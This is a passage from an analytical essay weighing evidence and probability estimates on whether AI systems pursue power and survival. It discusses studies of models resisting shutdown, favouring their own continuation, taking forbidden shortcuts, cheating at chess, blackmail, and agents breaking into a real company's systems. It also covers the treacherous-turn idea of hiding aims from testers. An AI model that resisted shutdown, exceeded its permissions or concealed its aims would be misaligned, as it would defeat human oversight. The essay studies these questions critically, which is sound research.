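Yufei He and colleagues (2025) built a broader benchmark, InstrumentalEval, which tests whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) class it as a mixture of tests of what models can do and tests of what they tend to do. This makes the results hard to use here, because Goal Pursuit is about tendencies, and a model that can copy itself when the scenario pushes it to may never do so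 otherwise.

### Lessons from Nim Chimpsky

In the 1970s, the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, hoping to show that apes could learn language. Other researchers had reported striking examples, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. When Terrace systematically reviewed his recordings of Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs, and that much of what looked like language was Nim signing almost at random until he got food.

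Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think research on scheming is repeating some of these mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that assumes too much about what models believe and want. For example, one study counted how often models cheated at chess against a strong program. o3 did appear to cheat, since it tried to rewrite the position in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just have been playing badly.

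Present AI systems also offer a good way to test whether a claim is convincing mainly because the story attached to it is frightening. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend dessert A, then tells it that dessert B is better, and the model wavers between them. Nobody would call this a threat to humanity. Yet a model that wavers between "finish the problems" and "shut down" may be showing the same behavior.

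Their criticisms, together with Google's, leave four main rivals to the idea that models pursue survival or power:

- The instructions were ambiguous.
- The model was playing a role that the scenario suggested.
- It had learned from its training text how AI systems, or people, are supposed to behave when someone threatens them.
- The setting was so contrived that it left the model little else to do.

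Summerfield and colleagues compare a role-playing model to an actor who betrays his friends on stage. We learn very little from his performance about how he treats them at home. The comparison is useful, but an actor who plays a thief gives the jewels back after the show, whereas an AI agent playing a ruthless assistant might have access to a real bank account. Role-play is a rival explanation of the model's motive, but it gives us little reason to think the behaviour is either safe or dangerous.

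Training text is a plausible cause because it can produce the behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on short answers in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving, because shutting it down would lose unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. The researchers then tested the models on 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, each up to eight turns long. The trained behaviour carried over to these scenarios, most strongly when the training answers gave reasons for keeping the model running. In one conversation that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its survival but neither refused nor deceived anyone. These results don't show that text explains the behaviour of models that nobody trained in this way.

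Contrived settings result partly from how researchers look for the behaviour. In introducing its paper *Propensity Inference*, the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges the criticism that deliberately searching for troubling behaviour doesn't show how common it is in ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues note that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

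### Experiments that separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one feature of a situation and keep the rest the same. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, argue that removing contrived features is worth the effort before studying why a model acted as it did, because many motives can lead to the same action. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that a troubling action doesn't establish that a model is misaligned, since confusion can cause it too. Its method starts by listing possible causes, and the paper provides six environments to practise on.

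*Instrumental Choices* is probably the best experiment of this kind on instrumental convergence. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-like tasks, such as fixing a budget shortfall or finishing an analysis before a machine shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team or tampering with the shutdown controls. There were eight versions of each task, and each model did every version three times, making 1,680 runs.

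Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The comparisons between versions are more interesting than the total:

| Change to the task | Effect on how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | Up from 1.9% to 17.6% |
| Permitting the shortcut | Up by 6.2 percentage points |
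| Making a permitted shortcut useless | Down by 7.6 points |
| Making the forbidden rule vague | Up by 4.8 points |
| Saying that success is critical | No change |
| Adding that the model's existence is at stake | Down by 0.5 points |

The third row is direct evidence for means-ends reasoning. The model had permission to take the shortcut in both versions, and the only planned difference was whether the shortcut helped. The percentages correspond to 17 shortcuts in 210 runs when the shortcut was useful and 1 in 210 when it wasn't. The last row is evidence against a general concern with survival, or at least against one that a sentence in the prompt can bring out.

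The study also addresses the other rival explanations fairly well. The prompts didn't mention the shortcut or ask the model to play a character, and a review found only 11 runs in which a model clearly said it might be in a test. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later audit confirmed, the model tried the official procedure first. When that procedure failed, one model moved 500 credits from another team and said the finance department could sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user, and they warn that some of the shortcuts in the study aren't standard examples of instrumental convergence.

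*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) appears to provide much stronger evidence for a general tendency. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, an older one in use and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model faced 1,000 such choices twice, once told that it was the system in use and once that it was the replacement. Favouring itself both times counted as self-preservation bias. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

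Since the scores were the same both times, ambiguity about them can't explain the reversal, but role-play can. Someone who has to argue one side of a debate, then the other, will also contradict himself. To address this, Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge as outsiders. They report that the outsider's verdicts generally match the replacement's, which suggests that the distortion comes from the system facing removal. However, for the model whose results they plot in detail, the outsider mostly agrees with the system in use when the two scores are close, which is where the bias is usually largest. In those cases, the replacement may be the one overselling itself. It would help to add a condition in which the model speaks for somebody else's product. If the model were just as biased there, self-preservation would explain little of the bias.

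Letting one open model from the Chinese company Alibaba reason at length cut its bias from 77% to 33%. This is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because a self-preserving planner should protect itself at least as well when it has more time to think. Part of the drop could be concealment, since telling the reasoning version that it was in an evaluation cut the figure further, to 20%. But a simpler explanation is that careful reasoning helped the model compare the scores instead of acting out its role. A low bias figure isn't always a sign of good judgement. In a test with real models' published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to nearly any rival, including some with worse scores.

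### From results to likelihood ratios

One form of the general claim is that a certain model prefers to stay on strongly enough to disobey a clear instruction to shut down. Suppose someone starts at even odds on this claim, then sees the model resist shutdown in an experiment with conflicting instructions. They think this result had a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.5 if a rival claim is true instead. Their odds become 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is a credence of about 62%.

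They then hear that someone will repeat the experiment with the ambiguity removed. Given what they have already seen, they expect the model to go on resisting with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The two possible outcomes have very different effects:

| Result with clear instructions | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model still resists | 0.6/0.1 = 6 | 9.6 | About 91% |
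| The model complies | 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 | 0.71 | About 42% |

All these probabilities are illustrative, but the second row matches what Google DeepMind found. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, the two experiments together should leave someone slightly less convinced of this claim than before either one. For Grok 4, which kept resisting under several of Palisade's clarified prompts, they should leave someone somewhat more convinced, but not as much as 91%, because Grok 4 nearly always complied with the strongest wording.

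More runs of the ambiguous version would have been almost no help, because the two explanations predict roughly the same rate of resistance.

The same method gives a very different answer for the narrow version. In *Instrumental Choices*, the number of shortcuts fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut stopped being useful. Suppose someone thinks a drop like this had a probability of 0.7 if models choose shortcuts because they help, and 0.05 if they choose them for unrelated reasons. (These numbers are also illustrative, and 0.05 may be too high.) Starting from even odds, this one comparison raises their confidence in the narrow version to 93%. That figure doesn't apply to the general version, because a model with no interest in survival or resources beyond its task would have produced the same drop.

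### Two findings from 2026

Tests set in fictional offices can't show whether agents would do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

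This partly answers the complaint about contrived settings, because the company was real and had not agreed to take part. It also shows that narrow pursuit of a task can cause serious harm on its own. But if METR is right about the motive, the agents sought access to do well on the evaluation. An agent seeking power more generally would have had reasons to keep its access afterwards, hide it, or use it for purposes unrelated to the score. Evidence that the agents had done any of these things would have supported the general version much more strongly.

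The 700 agents were closely related systems working on the same evaluation and exchanging messages, so their decisions were far from independent. As evidence about AI systems in general, the incident is much closer to one observation than to 700. The agents were also assigned to hack, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than it would be if they had been booking flights.

The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) of another test. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. "Unsanctioned" means only that nobody had authorised the action. An agent might exceed its permissions because it misread them, because it found a quicker way to finish, or because it was collecting access it could use later. Only the last is specific evidence for convergence on power. Researchers could investigate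 which it was by repeating the runs with the unauthorised action made useless for the task. If the agents still took it just as often, the narrow version would not explain why.

### When good behaviour is weak evidence

So far, compliance has counted against the claim that models seek power. This reasoning fails if a system can hide its goals. Bostrom called one version of the problem the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak because it expects people to shut it down otherwise, and stops behaving well once they can't.

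As an illustration, suppose someone is 20% confident that a system has dangerous aims, and the system then behaves well throughout a long series of tests. A harmless system would pass these tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 30% of the time, that confidence should fall to about 7%. But if a dangerous system were a skilled deceiver and would pass 98% of the time, the same tests would provide almost no evidence, and confidence should fall only to 19.8%.

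In a 2015 paper, John Danaher compared Bostrom's treacherous turn argument to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists answer the problem of evil by saying that suffering which seems pointless may serve purposes beyond our understanding, so its apparent pointlessness isn't evidence against God. Danaher thought Bostrom's argument was similar, because it holds that a superintelligence that seems friendly may have plans we can't detect. Critics of sceptical theism object that if we can never tell whether an evil is pointless, it's unclear how we can trust our moral judgement about anything, or why we should prevent any particular evil. Danaher argued that accepting the treacherous turn might limit what we can learn about AI just as drastically. One could take this as a reason to reject the argument, or as a further reason to fear building such systems at all.

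*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a 2025 essay by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, makes a related complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that the book's theory makes no clear predictions that can be checked before superintelligence arrives, so nothing present systems do can count against the theory.

One reply is that a claim can be true even if nobody can safely test it. A warning that a bridge will collapse under a hundred lorries isn't refuted when it holds ten, and it would be foolish to test it with all hundred. This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes that the claim is false, but it gives no reason to be more confident that the claim is true. People who dismiss models' compliance as concealment can't also treat blackmail as strong confirmation, because a theory that can't lose support when models behave well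 also can't gain much when they misbehave.

A better reply is that the comparison with God fails, because hiding one's aims takes particular abilities that researchers can check for separately. A system has to know that people are testing it, recognise what they hope to see, and act accordingly over thousands of runs without a slip. Weak systems can't do all of this, so their good behaviour is evidence about their aims. Researchers can also run a trial that nobody can run for divine purposes, in which they build a system with a secret aim and find out how often others detect it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three of the teams found it.

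Such trials give an estimate of the probability that a dangerous system would pass. The estimate will be too low for systems that hide their aims much better than the ones researchers build, so it needs revising as capabilities improve. Someone who expects concealment should therefore say in advance which systems are capable of it, and accept that good behaviour in less capable systems is evidence against the claim as it applies to those systems.

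### From present systems to more capable ones

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless people intervene. He doesn't think it follows that future systems will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe, and he gives four reasons. In Palisade's experiment, nothing terrible happened if the model carried on. The experiment was one study of one task. Most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from a single model. And Google's researchers removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly what to do.

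The first reason is the strongest. A system that cares at all about people should take an urgent request to shut down as a sign that something has gone badly wrong, and an interrupted maths quiz doesn't test whether a system does this. This reason is weaker for a system that doesn't care about people, or that has decided the person making the request is mistaken. The second reason is weaker than it was because there are now several other studies, but they measure different things, so their rates can't simply be pooled.

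Reviews of the wider evidence also give reason for caution. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. For each study, three of the team separately rated whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on whether its result would hold outside the experiment. The team judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They chose studies partly for their influence, so striking results are probably over-represented, and the models covered date from mid-2025 or earlier.

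Uuk and colleagues correctly say that these weaknesses prevent the studies from disconfirming the theoretical arguments, which may apply only to more capable systems. The same weaknesses also limit how much the studies can confirm those arguments.

The exact rates are the least useful findings to extrapolate. Changing the instructions took Grok 4 from near-constant resistance to almost none, so there is no reason to expect any model's current rate to hold for its successors. Resistance also may not rise with capability. The most capable models in Palisade's experiment resisted the most, but two of the leading models in *Instrumental Choices* never took a forbidden shortcut, and Migliarini and colleagues found no clear link between a model's bias and its score on hard science questions. Developers' training methods seem to matter at least as much as their models' capability.

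The narrow tendency is much more likely to carry over to more capable agents. Models from several developers took a forbidden route when the official one failed. When allowed to take a shortcut, they did so far more often if it was useful. Greater capability is no reason to expect this to vanish, since agents that give up when blocked are less useful, and developers train them to persist. More capable agents will also be able to find shortcuts that present ones miss. Better training in following rules could still outweigh these effects.

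Even a very low rate of resistance to shutdown may matter once a system is widely used. A model that complied in all 1,000 runs of a test could still resist an average of once per 1,000 requests. If it received a million shutdown requests a year, it would resist about 1,000 times. Most of these cases would presumably be harmless, but the test would not have revealed the risk of the others.

The general tendency is much harder to project because it depends on whether future training gives systems goals that outlast their tasks, and most of the experiments on present models used tasks that ended within hours. Researchers could learn more by running one fixed set of tests on each new generation of models and recording their predictions beforehand. A useful set would include long projects, clear permission to stop, and chances to gain access unrelated to the assigned work. If agents took those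 chances more often as their projects grew longer, that would be much better evidence about later systems than another high rate of resistance in a maths quiz.

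## Combining the considerations into a probability

One way to estimate the probability of a complicated claim is to split it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiply. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the claim that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Its argument is about systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion.

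| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It will become possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
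| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He got about 1% when he used low values for every premise and about 40% when he used high ones.

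Small disagreements about the premises can produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would make the product 12%, while lowering each by ten points would make it 1.8%.

Instrumental convergence mainly supports the third and fourth premises. Someone who found it unconvincing might halve the probability of each, which would reduce the total to 1.3%, but they would have no new reason to doubt the other four.

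### Starting from survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive for the next few thousand years. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
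- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

On this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first does, and so on. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance of working, it is 0.9^4, or about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.1^4, or 0.01%.

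Both methods multiply probabilities, but scepticism has opposite effects on them. Suppose someone distrusts specific stories about the future, and so gives a 10% chance to each step towards disaster and to each way of surviving. If they consider a story with four steps leading to disaster, they will conclude that disaster has a one in ten thousand chance. If they consider four ways to survive instead, they will put the chance of disaster at 66%.

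Cappelen and colleagues say that their framing puts the burden of proof on people who expect humanity to survive. This is a useful correction for anyone who has only looked for flaws in arguments for catastrophe. But a burden of proof isn't evidence, so switching it shouldn't change anyone's credence. If it does, at least one of their two estimates was wrong.

Describing a probability differently can make it look less reasonable, even if the steps of the argument stay the same. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's forum post about his work, noted that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident to the commenter. Another reader objected, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that Carlsmith's premises are about whether people will avoid a catastrophe, not whether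 they will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely, and that this may lower people's estimates of the risk. Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but he had made the two sets of numbers consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that framing hadn't influenced him. Giving the two versions to different people would be a better test.

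The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests using both methods to bound the probability of catastrophe. An argument for catastrophe usually covers only some of the routes to it, so Dung treats the resulting estimate as a lower bound. He treats the estimate based on a list of ways to survive as an upper bound, because such a list usually leaves some out. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be flawed.

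Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. You could overlook a reason, but you know the usual ones well enough that it probably wouldn't matter.

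The comparison seems too generous, because people have skipped many parties but nobody has yet lived alongside superhuman AI. The bounds also work only if the probabilities behind them are reasonable and both methods estimate the same event. Carlsmith's 5% and the 6% from the survival stories don't form a narrow range, because they estimate different events. Carlsmith's figure is for disempowerment by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years and don't count loss of political control alone as destruction.

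### Errors in multiplying

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, although a single result can't show that 2% was unreasonable. Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into stages. His main complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that Silver probably judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump, rather than by what he would believe after watching Trump get through all the earlier ones.

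This is the error of treating premises as independent. Suppose AI systems will turn out to be either hard to control or easy to control, with equal probability. Three premises each have a 90% chance of being true if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each premise has a 50% chance on its own, so multiplying gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, because learning that one is true makes it more likely that control is hard. (These numbers are illustrative.)

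One way to spot this error is to ask someone for the probability of a late premise, then ask again after they have imagined in detail a world where the earlier premises came true. If their answer never changes, they are probably not taking the earlier premises into account. Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises without the condition that the earlier premises are true. This is fine for examining them one at a time, but anyone who multiplied the probabilities of Thorstad's versions would make this error.

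Dependence can also make a later premise less likely. A trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting, which would lower the chance that the problem grows into a catastrophe.

A second error comes from people's reluctance to give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If ten premises each have a 95% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten are true is 60%. Someone who won't go above 80% for any of them will get at most 11%. A person making this error will get a lower overall probability after splitting a premise in two, even though they have learned nothing new. Carlsmith checked for it by reducing his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this check is limited because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

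Carlsmith also warns that using very few premises can hide how many separate conditions must hold. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and some events do require many conditions, so an estimate isn't wrong just because it has many stages. Anyone who calls such an estimate fallacious should be able to name the stage whose probability is too low.

The third error is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. This error is likely if it is easy to imagine the conclusion coming true even when one of the premises is false. Carlsmith notes that people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and that systems lacking one of his three properties might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a route that fits his premises even less well, in which gradual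 changes to institutions permanently take away people's ability to shape their future, without any single catastrophe.

Adding routes can inflate the total, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance because that seems suitably small, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If the true chance of each were 1%, the total would be about 10%. If the total keeps rising as someone divides the same routes more finely, it is as suspicious as one that keeps falling as they add premises.

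### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a correct calculation gives the right answer only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument can fail because of a flaw in the theory, a flaw in the model or a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the outcome and A means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

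The argument itself supplies only the first quantity on the right, P(X|A). Suppose an argument says that a kind of AI system has a 90% chance of seeking power. Someone is 60% confident in the argument and would put the chance at 20% if it turned out to be unsound. Their credence should be 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. (These numbers are illustrative.)

The correction matters most for extremely small probabilities. Ord and colleagues use the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below 10^-40. Suppose the argument for that figure has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a million. The overall probability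 is then about one in a billion, which is 10^31 times larger than the physicist's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

The same correction lowers very high estimates. Someone who thinks the argument for catastrophe is practically a proof should ask how often equally convincing arguments about new technology have contained a mistake. Even Carlsmith, who gives a fairly low probability, suspects that detailed pictures of the future like his are generally wrong.

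P(X|not A) is the hardest quantity to estimate. A network could gather resources out of habit even if the theorems about ideal agents didn't apply to it, so it is a mistake to treat this probability as zero, as sceptics sometimes do. One way to estimate it is to imagine never having heard the argument and ask how likely X would seem given everything else.

### A worked assessment

This illustrative assessment is about AI agents that outperform human experts at most work done on a computer. It supposes that people have built them by 2035. The three claims are:

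- Goal Realization: more resources and continued operation would help most of these agents achieve most of their goals.
- Goal Pursuit: most of these agents will gather resources or avoid shutdown in over 10% of their opportunities, even when their current task gives them no reason to.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: most of these agents would try to take permanent control from people if they had a better than even chance of succeeding.

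We give Goal Realization a credence of 0.95, with a range from 0.85 to 0.99. This credence depends most on what we compare the extra resources with. If the claim were that extreme resources help more than moderate ones, Sharadin's examples might lower the credence to 0.5, a much larger change than any present experiment would justify.

We can apply the formula for faulty arguments to Goal Pursuit. Let A be the claim that the argument from usefulness to pursuit is sound for these agents, meaning that resources would help them and that they plan towards lasting goals roughly as the theory assumes. If the first condition has a probability of 0.95 and the second has a probability of 0.42 given the first, A has a probability of about 0.4.

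Suppose Goal Pursuit has a 0.8 chance of being true if the argument is sound, since competing values might still outweigh the benefits of power. If the argument isn't sound, suppose it has a 0.2 chance, because agents might seek power from habit or by imitating people. The credence is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Present tests of this general tendency give mixed results and mostly use short tasks, so they get a combined likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the credence at 0.44. (This ratio should cover only results that didn't already influence the other inputs. Otherwise the same evidence would count twice.)

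Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires the agents to put little or no weight on people's interests, which has a probability of 0.2 if Goal Pursuit is true. Agents like that must also want power enough to take permanent control, which has a probability of 0.5. Its probability is therefore 0.44 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.04.

In the following table, each row changes one input and keeps the others at their central values:

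| Claim | Input | Low, central and high values | Credence in the claim at the low and high values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Pursuit | The argument is sound | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.32 to 0.56 |
| Goal Pursuit | Goal Pursuit is true if the argument is sound | 0.6, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Goal Pursuit | Goal Pursuit is true if the argument is not sound | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| Goal Pursuit | Likelihood ratio from present tests | 0.7, 1, 1.5 | 0.35 to 0.54 |
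| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Goal Pursuit is true | 0.15, 0.44, 0.80 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | The agents put little weight on people | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Such agents would go as far as taking control | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.02 to 0.07 |

The probability of Goal Pursuit ranges from 0.15 with every input at its low value to 0.80 with every input at its high value, and that of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit ranges from 0.0015 to 0.32. Because the inputs are related, these extremes are more likely than they would be if the inputs were independent. Someone who thinks training is hard to control, for example, will probably choose high values for several inputs.

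The credence in Goal Pursuit depends most on whether the argument is sound, and the main uncertainty there is whether training produces agents that plan towards lasting goals. Goal Realization hardly matters, since raising it from 0.85 to 0.99 would add less than four percentage points to Goal Pursuit. The credence in Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depends most on how much weight the agents put on people. Research on that could lower the credence from 0.04 to about 0.01 or raise it to about 0.11, whereas another proof that power is useful would hardly change it.

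Cappelen and colleagues divide the problem differently. They suggest asking how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. The assessment above leaves out how people treat AI systems, so it may miss the possibility that an agent with some concern for people would turn against them if they kept frustrating its goals and replacing it.

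The final credence also differs from the probability of a catastrophe, which could be lower because the agents might never get an opportunity to cause one, or higher because a few unusual agents might be enough.

### Averages and ranges

Multiplying central values can be misleading when the inputs are very uncertain. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 competition essay, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but he emphasized the spread of possible values because he thought averages were misleading for chains of uncertain probabilities. He calculated that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

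The claim that the risk is probably below 3% can be true even if the overall probability of catastrophe is much higher. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%. The risk is probably below 3%, but the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.2, or about 8%. Someone who has to bet on catastrophe should use the 8%. Someone deciding what to research should also consider how far apart the two possible risks are, since finding out which is correct would be very valuable.

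### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, a person should replace a single credence with an imprecise one, which is a set of probabilities such as everything from 0.15 to 0.80. This differs from a spread like Bates's because it assigns no likelihoods to the values in the set, so there are no weights for averaging them.

An imprecise credence avoids false precision, but someone still has to choose its endpoints, and it can widen or fail to narrow when evidence arrives. In the earlier example, two people saw the same test result, and their credences rose from 0.01 and 0.2 to about 0.05 and 0.56. If one person's credence had been the whole range from 0.01 to 0.2, that result would have widened it, and only further results would have narrowed it. A credence that started as the full range from 0 to 1 would never narrow.

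Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise credences also lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone offers you two bets on Goal Pursuit, one after the other. The first loses you $10 if Goal Pursuit is true and wins you $15 if it is false. The second wins you $15 if it is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But with a credence from 0.15 to 0.80, you could refuse the first because it loses money on average at 0.80, and refuse the second because it loses money on average at 0.15.

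One reply is that you could accept the second bet because you remember refusing the first, much as Thornley's agent with incomplete preferences avoids options worse than those it has already turned down. This seems to answer Elga's example, but it doesn't help with a one-off decision where the best option depends on which value in the range you use. A range is therefore a good way to describe the evidence, but people who have to choose will often also need a single number or an extra rule.

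### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on either single numbers or ranges. They argue that a trustworthy probability normally comes from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory, and that estimates of existential risk from AI have neither. Presenting a guess as a percentage, which they call "pseudo-quantification", makes it look like a measurement. They also argue that nobody can measure how good forecasters are at predicting rare or unique events.

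Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 5% chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates gave that outcome an 82% probability, and the second's gave it 36%. The outcome therefore favors the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, even though the second's estimates were five times as high.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities let us keep track of who predicts AI progress accurately. She thinks policymakers should use them alongside tools such as scenario planning. Tracking accuracy is a good reason to ask for probabilities about the next few years, but a weaker reason to ask for probabilities of catastrophe, since a good record on near-term benchmarks may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

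*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) has a better reply, which is that the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers routinely have to use rough, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. Evidence too poor to support a risk estimate of 10% is also too poor to justify acting as if the risk were 0.01%.

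Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't treat 5% and 10% as meaningfully different estimates of this risk. But their objection weakens the final figure more than it weakens the steps used to reach it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title refers to the probability that AI destroys humanity, shows that quite different scenarios can give the same total while implying different economic growth and welfare. A policymaker may therefore learn more from knowing that two experts disagree about whether oversight will work than from knowing that their estimates are 5% and 20%.

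### Theories that are partly true

Ngo's objection in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024) would apply even if we had excellent evidence. He argues that ideal reasoning should allow for degrees of truth between true and false, and should use whole models of the world instead of separate statements.

Ngo gives the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend never considered that people might genetically engineer themselves into another species or upload their minds to computers, there may be no fact about whether the claim would be true in those cases.

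Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis could be partly true. For example, capable agents might often take resources without permission and protect themselves until their tasks are finished, but let people change their goals. A credence of 0.5 in the thesis could mean being unsure whether all of it is true or being sure that about half of it is, and these lead to different predictions.

Critics on LessWrong replied that ordinary probability can handle such cases if we specify what a claim means in its context, or assign probabilities within a model that leaves some questions uncertain even when we know all the physical facts. They thought degrees of truth did little to solve the problem. Ngo later regretted opening with degrees of truth, because his more important point was about models.

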